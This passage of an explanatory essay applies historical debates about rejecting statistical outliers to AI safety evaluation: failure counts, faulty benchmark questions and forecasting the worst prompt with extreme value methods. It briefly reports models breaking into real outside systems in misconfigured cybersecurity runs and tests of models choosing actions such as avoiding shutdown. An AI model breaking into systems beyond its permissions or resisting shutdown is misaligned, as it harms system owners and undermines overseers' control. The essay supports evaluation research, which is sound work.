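A higher premium adds little protection. Lowering it to 1% raises *C* to 3.37, Wright's old limit, but the smallest error that the rule reliably catches rises only from 5.1σ to 5.4σ. Peirce's rule has a higher premium. Anscombe also gives a formula for when the standard deviation is estimated from the same data. With Peirce's thresholds, the formula gives a premium for the first round alone of between 5% and 6% for 60 readings and roughly 20% for ten.

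The insurance gives almost no protection to an evaluator who repeats a measurement only three or five times and has no independent knowledge of the spread. For three readings and a 2% premium, an extra error must reach about 79 standard deviations before the rule has an even chance of removing it. Anscombe called this "utterly useless and absurd" and conjectured that such rules would have little power with fewer than about 30 degrees of freedom (here, one less than the number of readings).

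### The premium on failure counts

Anscombe's premium, the accuracy lost by discarding sound readings, is low for Gaussian data because few sound readings fall beyond the rejection limit. Those that do are equally likely to be high or low, so deleting them does not bias the average. Failure counts lack both features, because every failure is a 1 among many 0s and every deletion therefore lowers the estimated failure rate.

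Suppose a model fails on 5% of runs and the grader makes no mistakes. An evaluator who estimates the failure rate by counting failures in 60 runs will have a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. A rule that discards every failure, as Peirce's rule does when there are seven in 60, gives an estimate of zero, which is wrong by 5 points every time. Its mean squared error is 3.2 times the count's. With 600 runs it would be 32 times the count's, because the count becomes more accurate while the rule's estimate stays at zero.

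The result reverses for rarer failures. If the true rate is 1%, always reporting zero has a mean squared error about 39% smaller than that of counting failures over 60 runs. Mean squared error is the wrong measure of loss here, because it leads to the absurd conclusion that an evaluator who expects less than about one failure should report zero without running the test.

Anscombe allowed for measures other than variance, but used variance because he had in mind errors such as those in assaying a drug, which are one small source of uncertainty among many. The doctor also judges the dose roughly, and the patient measures out only an approximate teaspoonful. In a safety evaluation, a developer may decide whether to release a model based on the measured failure rate. At a million queries a day, a rate of 1% means about 10,000 failures a day, and an estimate of zero misses all of them. An evaluator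 should therefore treat understating the rate as worse than overstating it. Rejecting failures as outliers removes what the evaluation was meant to measure, so it can do more harm than the errors it is meant to guard against.

The rule also offers less protection for failure counts. A slipped decimal point can move a mean by any amount, but a false flag among 60 runs adds only 1.7 percentage points to the failure rate. This can still matter a lot if the true rate is close to zero. But the rule cannot remove a false flag without also removing the real failures, because the evaluator records both as 1 and they lie at the same distance from the mean. In Anscombe's example, the rule discards 98% of errors of 5.1σ and only one sound reading in 585, whereas in failure counts it discards false flags and real failures in equal proportion.

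Anscombe's argument covers only averages, and even for those he wanted genuine outliers reported. He also warned that when most of the variability in a farm's or factory's output is inherent, the mean yield is "inescapably what ought to be measured", and a median cannot replace it. A failure rate is this kind of mean, because the differences between runs come largely from the model and the evaluator wants to know how often the model fails.

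### Giving outliers less weight

Many later statisticians still wanted to protect the average but gave up outright rejection. Jeffreys (1932), in *An Alternative to the Rejection of Observations*, explained the problems with a sharp cutoff. One rejection can lead to another, as with Peirce's rule, and after several rounds the mean may no longer represent the observations. A reading 3σ out may be sound while one 2σ out is faulty, so Jeffreys treated the probability of a fault as rising continuously with distance. He thought it unsatisfactory in principle to discard one reading completely while giving full weight to another at a similar distance.

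The astronomer Simon Newcomb, who had studied under Benjamin Peirce at Harvard, had already developed a method that avoids this by giving less weight to readings that disagree with the rest. Guttorp recounts in *Simon Newcomb* that Newcomb had earlier found that observations of Mercury crossing the face of the sun had heavier tails than a Gaussian, even after he removed some extreme values. Newcomb explained the pattern as a mixture of Gaussians, since the set combined observations of different precision.

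For example, suppose 95% of readings have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 10. A reading 2 units from the centre then has about a 4% chance of belonging to the imprecise group. At 3 units the chance is 31%, and at 4 units it is 94%. An analyst can reduce a reading's weight as this probability rises, so no reading drops from full weight to none. Edgeworth admired Newcomb's attempt to calculate the "Evil" that errors cause, but noted that Newcomb took it to be proportional to the square of the error. Even Gauss had admitted that this assumption was partly arbitrary, and it breaks down for rare failures.

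Edgeworth listed the median as another method. One of his examples has seven measurements of unequal precision: 31, 45, 43, 100, 43, 47.5 and 100. The true value is 45. The mean is 58.5, because two of the least precise measurements are far too high, but the median is 45. In the copper data, the slipped decimal point moves the median only from 3.24 to 3.38.

One modern robust method that the Analytical Methods Committee recommends combines these ideas. The analyst starts from the median and estimates the standard deviation from the readings' typical distance to it. The analyst then moves any reading more than 1.5 standard deviations away in to that distance and averages the adjusted readings. Repeating these two steps from each new average soon gives a stable answer. For the copper data it is about 3.2, and it would be the same if the entry of 28.95 were 289.5. The analyst never has to decide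 whether the other high reading, 5.28, is an outlier.

None of these methods works for a count of rare failures. If a pass is scored 0 and a failure 1, the median of 60 runs with 7 failures is 0, and it would still be 0 with 29 failures. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* advises against using the median for discrete data, because the share of values above it may be only 5% or 10% instead of half. With 7 failures, that share is 11.7%, which is the failure rate.

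A trimmed mean, which drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest results, does no better. Dropping six from each end leaves one failure in 48 runs, or 2.1%, and dropping seven leaves none. The Committee's method, which pulls distant readings toward the center, gives about 3.4%, compared with the observed 11.7%. A mixture model could help describe a test in which some prompts are much more dangerous than others. But if the evaluator gives the dangerous prompts less weight because they are unusual, the estimate is again too low.

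According to the Committee, a robust average estimates the mean of the "reliable" observations, which makes sense only if those observations are the majority. In a test for rare failures, most observations are passes. The Committee acknowledged that the outliers in a trial are sometimes its only valid observations, and said that no statistical procedure could redeem such a trial.

### Where the protection is useful

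AI evaluators also measure quantities for which the argument works. Suppose an evaluator times 60 runs of the same task to find out how long it usually takes. Fifty-nine runs take about 40 seconds, and the log records 4,000 seconds for the other because the computer went to sleep. The mean is 106 seconds, which isn't close to any of the recorded times, and the median is about 40. A misplaced decimal point in a billing record can distort the average cost of a run in the same way, and a person who types 90 instead of 9 can distort the average of many people's severity scores for one transcript. In all these cases the scale has many values, the evaluator wants a typical figure, and a single error can be far larger than the ordinary spread.

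Whether to limit the influence of extreme observations still depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who needs the total cost of a thousand runs must include the expensive ones, because the bill will include them. Someone who wants to know how long the slowest users wait also needs the slow runs.

Even for estimating a typical time, Peirce's rule is rarely the best choice. Run times can be much longer than usual but can't fall below zero, so the rule would discard too many slow but genuine runs, as it would with C. S. Peirce's key-press delays. The median and the Committee's method both avoid this. The Committee also suggests comparing a robust average with the ordinary one, since a marked difference is a reason to examine the data carefully. In the timing example, the gap between 40 and 106 seconds would give the evaluator reason to check the log.

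## The case for excluding a result only when its cause is known

If the log shows that the computer went to sleep during the 4,000-second run, the evaluator can exclude that run for a reason unrelated to its length. The evaluator would also have to exclude a 45-second run with the same fault. Some scientists have held that a known fault is the only good reason to exclude an observation, and that distance from the average is never enough.

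This view is older than Peirce's rule. Harter (1974), in *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives*, records that in 1778 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli questioned astronomers' habit of rejecting observations that looked too far off while giving all the others equal weight. Bernoulli would reject an observation only if some accident had made it questionable. Jean Baptiste Delambre, who helped measure the arc used to define the metre, also opposed dropping an observation simply because it disagreed with others of its kind. In 1811, while calculating the orbit of the asteroid Pallas, Gauss left out the tenth of his twelve equations because he did not trust the kind of observation behind it.

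### Bessel, Airy and Rider

Friedrich Bessel stated the strictest version of this view in 1838, in a work on land surveying. As Anscombe reports, Bessel wrote that he had never rejected an observation merely for its large residual, and that every completed observation should count equally. He believed that only following this rule strictly could remove arbitrariness from his results. The word "completed" may have left him some room for exclusions, since an observer who saw a cloud cross the star could abandon the attempt before there was a result that could influence the decision.

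An earlier calculation shows what Bessel wanted to avoid. In 1755 Roger Boscovich tried to calculate the Earth's flattening at the poles from five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude. Each of the ten possible pairs of measurements gave a different answer. According to Harter, the average of all ten led to a flattening of 1/255, and dropping the two most discrepant led to 1/195. Boscovich was satisfied with neither. The modern value is about 1/298, so the average that kept the discrepant results was closer. That may have been luck, and Boscovich could not have known which average to choose from the ten numbers alone.

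George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, raised this objection to Peirce's rule in an 1856 letter to the *Astronomical Journal*. Harter quotes Airy's conclusions that probability theory "fails in all questions applying to errors of extreme magnitude" and that the size of a residual can never by itself justify rejection. Airy still allowed rejection where the astronomer's own best estimate supported it. The American astronomer Joseph Winlock replied in the same volume. *Miscellaneous Investigations 1851-1865*, an annotated bibliography, notes that the reply considers Airy's objections in detail.

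To illustrate Airy's point about extreme errors, suppose that one reading in 1,000 is a blunder and that every blunder is at least five standard deviations from the mean. If the sound readings are Gaussian, a reading that far out is about 1,700 times as likely to be a blunder as to be sound. If they instead follow the double exponential, the heavier-tailed curve that fitted C. S. Peirce's key-press delays better, about one sound reading in 1,200 is that far out, and such a reading is only slightly more likely to be a blunder than to be sound. With 60 readings, an analyst has almost no evidence about which curve applies at that distance.

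Paul Rider, an American statistician, reviewed the published rejection criteria in 1933. In a passage that Cockayne quotes, he wrote that the decision about a discordant observation "reduces to a question of common sense", and that an experienced observer's judgement should always have considerable influence. He thought probability tests could help but were hardly worthwhile if they took too much calculation, and he advised extreme caution about any criterion based on a complicated hypothesis.

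Rider also found that experts had misapplied Peirce's rule, which shows that people can get the arithmetic wrong even with a fixed rule. When Gould reworked Peirce's two examples for his 1855 tables, he rejected one observation in a case where Peirce had rejected two. According to Harter, Rider trusted neither result, because Gould had reused an incorrect standard deviation from Peirce's paper.

### The argument and the replies to it

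The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An analyst should exclude an observation only if it failed to measure what the analyst meant to measure.
2. A mistake and a real but unusual event can produce results equally far from the mean.
3. Peirce's rule, like other rules based on size, looks only at how far the observations lie from the mean and how many there are.
4. Therefore such a rule cannot tell a mistake from a discovery, and the analyst needs evidence about the cause.

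According to Harter, M. H. Doolittle in 1884 divided errors into instructive ones, which indicate errors in other observations, and uninstructive ones, such as pointing the telescope at the wrong object or writing down the wrong number. The larger the error, the more important it is to keep the observation if the error is instructive, or to remove it if the error is uninstructive. Doolittle criticized Peirce's rule because both of the probabilities it compares depend on the probabilities of instructive errors.

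Size can still count as evidence under the second premise. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 272 centimetres tall, so the mistyped height in the earlier example is humanly possible. An analyst who found it in a list of five employees would still be right to suspect a typing error, because almost nobody has ever been that tall and people often hit the wrong key. But that knowledge of heights and typing comes from outside the list. Size is even less useful for judging a recorded failure, because real failures and false flags are both recorded as 1.

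Someone who accepts Anscombe's comparison of rejection with insurance would reject the first premise and give up a few sound readings to protect the average. Another reply is that the cause often cannot be recovered. If the chemist's notebook is missing, nobody can prove that the copper reading of 28.95 has a slipped decimal point, and a strict follower of Bessel must leave the mean at 4.28. Cockayne thought that repeating the work would usually cost too much, and that an investigator without great experience in the field could not be sure the new results would be any more consistent.

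Mansfield Merriman offered a compromise in an 1884 textbook. He wrote that disagreement with other measurements does not usually justify rejection unless it is considerably greater than the published criteria require. Harter also quotes his practical rule that the observer should reject an observation with a residual larger than four or five "probable errors" (about 2.7 or 3.4 standard deviations) if the notebook shows something wrong with it. The observer uses distance from the mean to choose which observations to check, then relies largely on the written record to decide whether to reject them.

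Relying on judgement can also introduce bias. The experienced observer whom Rider trusted is often the person with the most to gain from a particular result. The economist William Stanley Jevons, who opposed excluding discrepant observations, warned in 1874 that arbitrary choice would allow "the fatal influence of bias", and that a number which looks wrong may turn out to be the true one. Even if every exclusion has a genuine cause, an analyst who searches for faults only in unwelcome results will find them only there, and the average will move in the welcome direction. Peirce's rule avoids this problem if the analyst commits to it in advance. Charles Schott of the Coast Survey still spoke well of the rule in 1878, after 20 years of use.

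### The Antarctic ozone measurements

The discovery of the ozone hole is often cited as a warning against rejecting outliers automatically. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply since the 1970s. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978. In the popular story, NASA missed the hole because its software deleted the low readings as errors.

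NASA scientists who worked on the data have disputed this. By their account, the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of overhead ozone) as possible errors but kept them. In 1984 the team noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica from the previous October. The satellite seemed to be wrong, because a ground instrument at the South Pole had recorded about 300 units, a normal amount, but the ground instrument turned out to be faulty. After Farman's paper appeared, NASA used the stored readings to show that the loss covered most of the continent.

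The scientists' account supports a ban on statistical flags less strongly than the popular story does. A flag based on size helped the team find the pattern, and it did little lasting damage because the readings were kept. But the episode does support the view that a reading's size alone cannot reveal its cause. The satellite's extreme readings were correct and the ordinary-looking ground reading was wrong, so a rule that rejected the most distant values would have removed the better data.

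### Flagging faulty test questions

Some AI researchers use statistics in the way Merriman suggested, to choose what people should examine. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for faulty questions in benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. They begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They assume that a model's total score captures everything the table can reveal about its ability. This assumption leads to the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

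1 / (1 + exp(−(θ*ᵢ* − *zⱼ*))),

where θ*ᵢ* is the model's ability and *zⱼ* is the question's difficulty.

Under this formula, a more capable model has a better chance on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to do better on the others too. A question on which weak models beat strong ones is suspicious, perhaps because its answer key is wrong. The researchers look for such questions using each question's average correlation with the other questions, a comparison of those associations with what chance would produce, and the question's correlation with the total score. A negative value on any of the three is a warning sign.

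The researchers first tried the three measures on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which an earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three clearly outperformed two simpler methods at finding those questions, but none found them all. For the main study, they used the first measure to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks and had people check them.

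| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Who checked the flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90 | 997 | A psychologist specializing in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's original authors |
| ThaiExam (Thai-language exams) | 40 | 560 | A native Thai speaker |
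| MedQA (medical board exams) | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two professionals |
| OpenBookQA (common-sense questions) | 91 | 500 | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |

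In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real flaws. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents 84% as the figure across all nine benchmarks, but the paper gives it as the maximum. Faulty questions can also be common in the benchmark as a whole. When people inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions, they found about 30% invalid, nearly all because of grading problems. A reviewer who picked 50 GSM8K questions at random could therefore expect to find about 15 bad ones.

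Many of the faults are easy to recognize once someone reads the question and the answers. One GSM8K problem asked for a total in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". An AIR-Bench prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores. On another AIR-Bench question, the grader passed any answer that included advice to consult a professional, whatever else it contained, which could hide real failures. Faults can also change rankings. The model DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the earlier review and second from the top after it.

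Truong and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could do the first reading. They gave OpenAI's o1 each of the first 100 GSM8K questions, with its answer key and some sample answers, and asked for a verdict and a short reason, which a person then checked. 98% of the questions that o1 called invalid were actually invalid.

The method has limits that matter for safety tests. It needs many different models. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations, but AIR-Bench had only 41. It also assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. If it measures several, a good question can correlate negatively with the others. The first measure becomes unstable when some combination of results never occurs. When failures are rare, for example, there will often be no model that fails both questions in a pair.

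Suppose 40 of the 41 models pass a safety question, and the one that fails has the best score on the rest of the test. The question's correlation with the total score will be negative, so the method will flag it. The grader may have made a mistake, or the question may have exposed a dangerous behaviour that only this model is capable of. A person who reads the transcript can probably tell which, but a program that automatically deleted flagged questions would remove the evidence in both cases.

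Removing a bad question affects every model's score, so it is harder to favour one developer this way than by excluding a single run. The researchers have also published the full list of questions they judged invalid, so others can dispute their choices. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers' reactions had been "mixed". Most accept that measurements need to be more reliable, but they are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

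### Excluding runs from a failure count

Drug companies face similar temptations, because they often pay for the trials of their own drugs and analyse the results. ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics in clinical trials, says that calling a value an outlier is most convincing when there are medical as well as statistical reasons to do so. It also says that any planned procedure for outliers must not favour one treatment in advance. If the trial's plan has no such procedure, the analysts should report one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes the outliers or reduces their effect, and discuss the differences. The guideline also describes a blind review, in which people check the data before they learn which patients received which treatment.

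Under ASTM's standard on outlying observations, E178, experimenters who know that they departed badly from the planned procedure should discard the result, whether or not it agrees with the others. They need no statistical test to do so.

Before the first run of a safety test, the evaluator can list the faults that will invalidate a run, such as a crashed tool, a prompt that the software cut short or a grader that read the wrong file. Reviewers should be able to establish each fault from the logs without knowing whether the run passed. Strange behaviour by the model does not belong on the list, since it may be what the test is meant to detect.

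The evaluator must then look for these faults in passes as well as failures. In the test with 7 failures in 60 runs, suppose a fault affected two of the failures and eight of the passes. An evaluator who checks only the failures will exclude two runs and report 5 failures in 58, or 8.6%. One who checks every run will exclude all ten faulty runs and report 5 failures in 50, or 10.0%. Both exclude only faulty runs, but the first makes the model look safer by leaving eight faulty passes in the count.

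Correcting the grader's mistakes creates the same problem. In Broadwater and Broadwater's check of 200 responses, the automated grader marked about 90 as failures. About 17 of those were false flags, and the grader missed about 23 other failures. If the human reviewer was right, the true count was about 96, so reviewing only the marked failures would have changed a fairly accurate count of about 90 to a much worse one of about 73. Nobody can read every pass in a test with millions of runs, but reviewers can read a random sample of passes to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

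Blinding is harder here than in a drug trial. Excluding a failure always lowers the failure rate, so a reviewer who knows that a run failed also knows which decision would help the developer, even with the developer's name hidden. One solution is to mix passes with failures, hide the grader's verdicts and use two reviewers. One checks the technical logs for faults on the list without reading the model's answer, and the other reads the answer and judges whether it was harmful.

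If a fault invalidated a run, the evaluator can repair the test and run it again, which is usually much easier than repeating a chemical analysis or observing another transit of Venus. But an evaluator should not rerun a test simply because the model failed it. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on every prompt, and the evaluator reruns each failure and counts it only if the model fails again. The measured rate will be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, even though every original failure was real. When a fault justifies reruns, the evaluator should replace every affected run, including the passes, and keep the original results on file.

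Finally, the evaluator publishes both counts, with the reason for each exclusion. In the example, the counts are 7 failures in 60 runs and 5 in 50. If a decision about releasing the model depends on which count is right, readers can examine the ten excluded runs. When reviewers cannot find a cause, the failure stays in both counts, because excluding it would be a guess. Both counts will therefore sometimes include a false flag.

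A model's behaviour can be real even when the test had a known fault. In the misconfigured cybersecurity runs that Anthropic investigated, models broke into real outside systems. An evaluator could reasonably exclude those runs from the score for the planned exercise, because the test did not run as designed, but would still need to report the break-ins prominently in the published results.

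## The case for measuring the extremes themselves

An evaluator who excludes only runs with a known fault must still decide how to treat the remaining extreme results. On a third view, those results are the most valuable part of the data. If a few prompts cause most of the harm, the evaluator needs to know how dangerous and how common the worst prompts are, and an average that leaves them out doesn't measure either.

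Evaluators who take this view mostly work with elicitation probabilities, because one prompt can be ten or a thousand times as dangerous as another.

### One prompt in a hundred

Suppose an evaluator estimates the elicitation probability of each of 100 prompts. The probability is 0.0001 for 95 prompts, 0.01 for four, and 0.3 for one. The average is just under 0.0035, so if users send prompts like these in the same proportions, 10,000 uses should produce about 35 failures. About 30 of those would come from the prompt at 0.3.

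The standard deviation of the 100 probabilities is 0.030, which puts that prompt 9.9 standard deviations from the mean. Peirce's threshold for one doubtful observation in 100 is about 2.85, so the rule rejects the prompt. The other 99 prompts average 0.0005, so the forecast for 10,000 uses falls from 35 failures to 5.

The forecast of 35 is uncertain because one prompt is weak evidence of how common such prompts are. If 1% of all prompts are this dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of containing two or more. The evaluator could easily have forecast 5 failures, or 65. It is sensible to test more prompts, especially ones that resemble the dangerous one, but an evaluator who has deleted that prompt has no reason to do so.

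### The largest of many draws

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a set, and engineers use it to plan for floods. A dyke may have to hold back the highest water in a thousand years, so an engineer with 50 years of records has to estimate a level that may not appear in them. Discarding the highest readings as outliers would make the dyke too low.

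The theory begins with the maximum of *n* independent draws from one distribution. If a single draw stays below *x* with probability *F*(*x*), all *n* stay below it with probability *F*(*x*)^*n*, so the maximum tends to grow with *n*. If one prompt in 10,000 is as dangerous as the one at 0.3, a test of 100 random prompts has a 1% chance of including one, and 10,000 uses have a 63% chance.

In the 1920s, Maurice Fréchet, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found that the largest of *n* draws, once shifted and rescaled, can approach only three kinds of distribution as *n* grows, if it approaches one at all. The largest of 1,000 draws is also the largest of ten maxima, each taken from 100 draws, so the limiting distribution must keep its shape when someone takes the largest of several draws from it. Only three families of distributions have this property.

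| Form | Where it arises | Effect of ten times as many draws on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Values with a hard upper limit, such as numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Moves it closer to the limit |
| Gumbel | Tails that thin out exponentially, or faster like the Gaussian's | Adds an amount that is constant for an exponential tail |
| Fréchet | Heavy tails that thin out only as a power of the value | Multiplies it by a roughly constant factor |

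The Gumbel form is easy to derive when the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is exactly e^(−*x*). All *n* draws then stay below *x* with probability (1 − e^(−*x*))^*n*, which for large *n* is very close to

exp(−e^(−(*x* − log *n*))).

This is the Gumbel distribution, shifted by log *n*. Taking ten times as many draws moves the whole curve up by log 10, or about 2.3, without changing its shape. An analyst who has seen how much the highest value rises from 100 draws to 1,000 can therefore estimate how much it will rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

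### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues apply this idea to language models. Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1 and often differ by many orders of magnitude, so the researchers first convert each one into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, 0.01 has −1.53, 0.3 has −0.19 and 0.99 has 4.60. Peirce's rule would still fail on this scale in the example of 100 prompts. The prompt at 0.3 is still 8.2 standard deviations from the mean. In round two the threshold drops to 2.60 standard deviations, and the four prompts at 0.01 are just beyond it at 2.66. The rule would delete all five prompts, and the forecast would fall to 1 failure.

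The method then assumes that the tail of the scores is of the Gumbel type. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, its logarithm should be nearly a straight line at high scores:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

The evaluator scores *m* test prompts and ranks them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from the original graphs that the *i*-th highest score counts as the level that a share *i*/(*m* + 1) of all prompts exceeds. A least-squares fit to the ten highest scores gives *a* and *b*. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts in deployment, the evaluator finds the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed,

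ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and converts it back into a probability.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. A straight-line extrapolation multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters, for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a failure probability of about 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.69, or 2%. This forecast is possible even if no test prompt produced a failure in an ordinary run.

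The researchers use an analogy to argue for a Gumbel tail. When developers train a language model for longer, its average prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training. Searching through more prompts for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimization, so −log *p* for the worst prompt might fall in a similar way. The analogy doesn't guarantee this, and the main evidence for the straight line is how well it has predicted.

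### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 kinds of dangerous request. The researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give a harmful answer. They used only 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

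They compared the method with a baseline that fits a Gaussian to all the scores and, like Peirce's rule, assumes that this Gaussian describes the extremes. Averaged over all the settings, the baseline's forecasts were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250, while the forecasts from the ten highest scores were off by 1.7, a factor of about 50. Underestimating the worst prompt is the more dangerous mistake, and the baseline did so in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the forecasts from the ten highest scores.

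| Test prompts | Prompts in deployment | Average log error, line through top ten | Average log error, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

With 100 test prompts and 10,000 in deployment, the line was no better than the Gaussian. Its advantage is clearer with 1,000 test prompts, perhaps because the top ten are then the top 1% rather than the top 10%, and so more likely to belong to the tail. The figures for 90,000 prompts are less certain, since 100,000 prompts per request allow only one division into sets of that size. An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but 72% of the line's forecasts came within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average.

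The line was much better than the Gaussian at forecasting how common dangerous prompts are. The researchers took test sets in which no prompt's probability exceeded some level, such as 0.5, and forecast the share of deployment prompts that would exceed it. The line's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, versus 3.7 for the Gaussian. A Gaussian that puts the extreme scores slightly too low can underestimate the share of prompts above a high level by a factor of thousands. For the chance of at least one failure when users send each prompt once, the errors were 1.3 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.5 for the Gaussian.

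In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, directly from the model's probabilities. This takes little compute and needs no grader, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the keyword. The average log error was only 0.17, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

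They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) for many different jobs and tested whether it would choose misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The line's forecasts of the worst probability were off by 0.05 on average, and the Gaussian's by 0.12. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

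Jones and colleagues list other limits. A forecast from ten scores depends on which prompts were in the test, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would cost too much. The test prompts always came from the same source as the deployment prompts, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

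### Ten points and one false flag

Ten points is a small sample for this kind of forecast. Even if the tail is straight, the best estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the earlier illustration, an error of that size in either direction would change the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 from 2% to about 0.9% or 4%. That is tolerable when the alternative is not knowing whether the figure is 2% or one in a million.

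A wrong score among the ten does more damage. Suppose the ten highest scores in the illustration lie exactly on the line, and false flags then raise the measured probability of the top prompt from 0.001 to 0.01. Refitting the line raises the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 from 2% to 30%. If false flags raised the top prompt's probability to 0.3, the forecast would be 99%. A single wild value can shift a least-squares line this much, though it would have little effect on the median or the other robust averages.

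A genuine 0.3 raises the forecast just as an erroneous one does, so trimming the highest score automatically could hide a warning that the developer needs. A person can instead read the flagged answers to the top ten prompts, which takes little time. The evaluator can also resample those prompts and refit the line with each one left out in turn. If the forecast depends on a single prompt, that prompt should be tested more before anyone relies on it.

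Using more points reduces the noise but can introduce another error, because the added points lie further from the extreme, where the tail may bend. Schwarzer and Niekum used the top 50 of 250 scores for some of their experiments because ten were too noisy. In one of their checks, on the probability a model assigned to the replies in real conversations, using 500 points instead of 10 made the average error about six times as large.

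They independently tested the original method, with ten points, on eleven open models from two families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They took real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and fitted each line from 44 prompts. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. This test was harsher than the original because it used fewer prompts and reported each model's worst case, but underestimates are the dangerous kind of error.

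Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts:

- **Noise from the ranks.** With ten points, the usual way of assigning shares to the ranks makes forecasts too high on average. This may be part of the reason that the original study had underestimates in only 34% of cases. Other ways of assigning the shares remove this bias, though not the scatter.
- **Curvature.** If the tail is heavier than exponential on the score scale, the line forecasts too little, and if it is lighter, too much.
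- **Missing kinds of prompt.** If a rare type of attack is absent from the test but present in deployment, the top ten scores describe only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

The third part is the most serious, because no way of drawing the line can correct it. An evaluator can deal with it only by finding the missing prompts or by changing the model. The two researchers tried the second approach, training small models so that forecasts from a few prompts would match the worst results on many. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Without a safeguard, though, such training can make forecasts accurate by making the model worse. In one set of runs, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' ordinary replies.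 A gentler version avoided this but cut the error by a factor of only about 3.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that a small sample can easily mislead. Zhou estimated the tail index, which is zero for a Gumbel-type tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 answers in the most toxic 5%, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard test of fit.

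Two more false results followed. The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and answers bunched just below that limit, which made the tails look very heavy. After a transformation removed the limit, the index was close to zero for most of the four models, and the largest had a slightly lighter tail. When Zhou compared the models at five cutoffs for what counts as extreme, one pair appeared to differ at only one of them, so an analyst who reported only that cutoff would have published a false finding. Zhou recommends fixing the sample size and the analysis in advance, and showing how the estimate changes with the cutoff.

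By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index between two models takes about 1,570 extreme observations for each. Jones and colleagues use only ten, but they do not estimate the index. They assume that it is zero and estimate only a slope and an intercept, which takes far less data but could make the forecast inaccurate if the assumption is wrong. Zhou's corrected estimates are roughly compatible with the assumption, although they concern toxicity scores rather than elicitation probabilities.

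### Better measurements of rare failures

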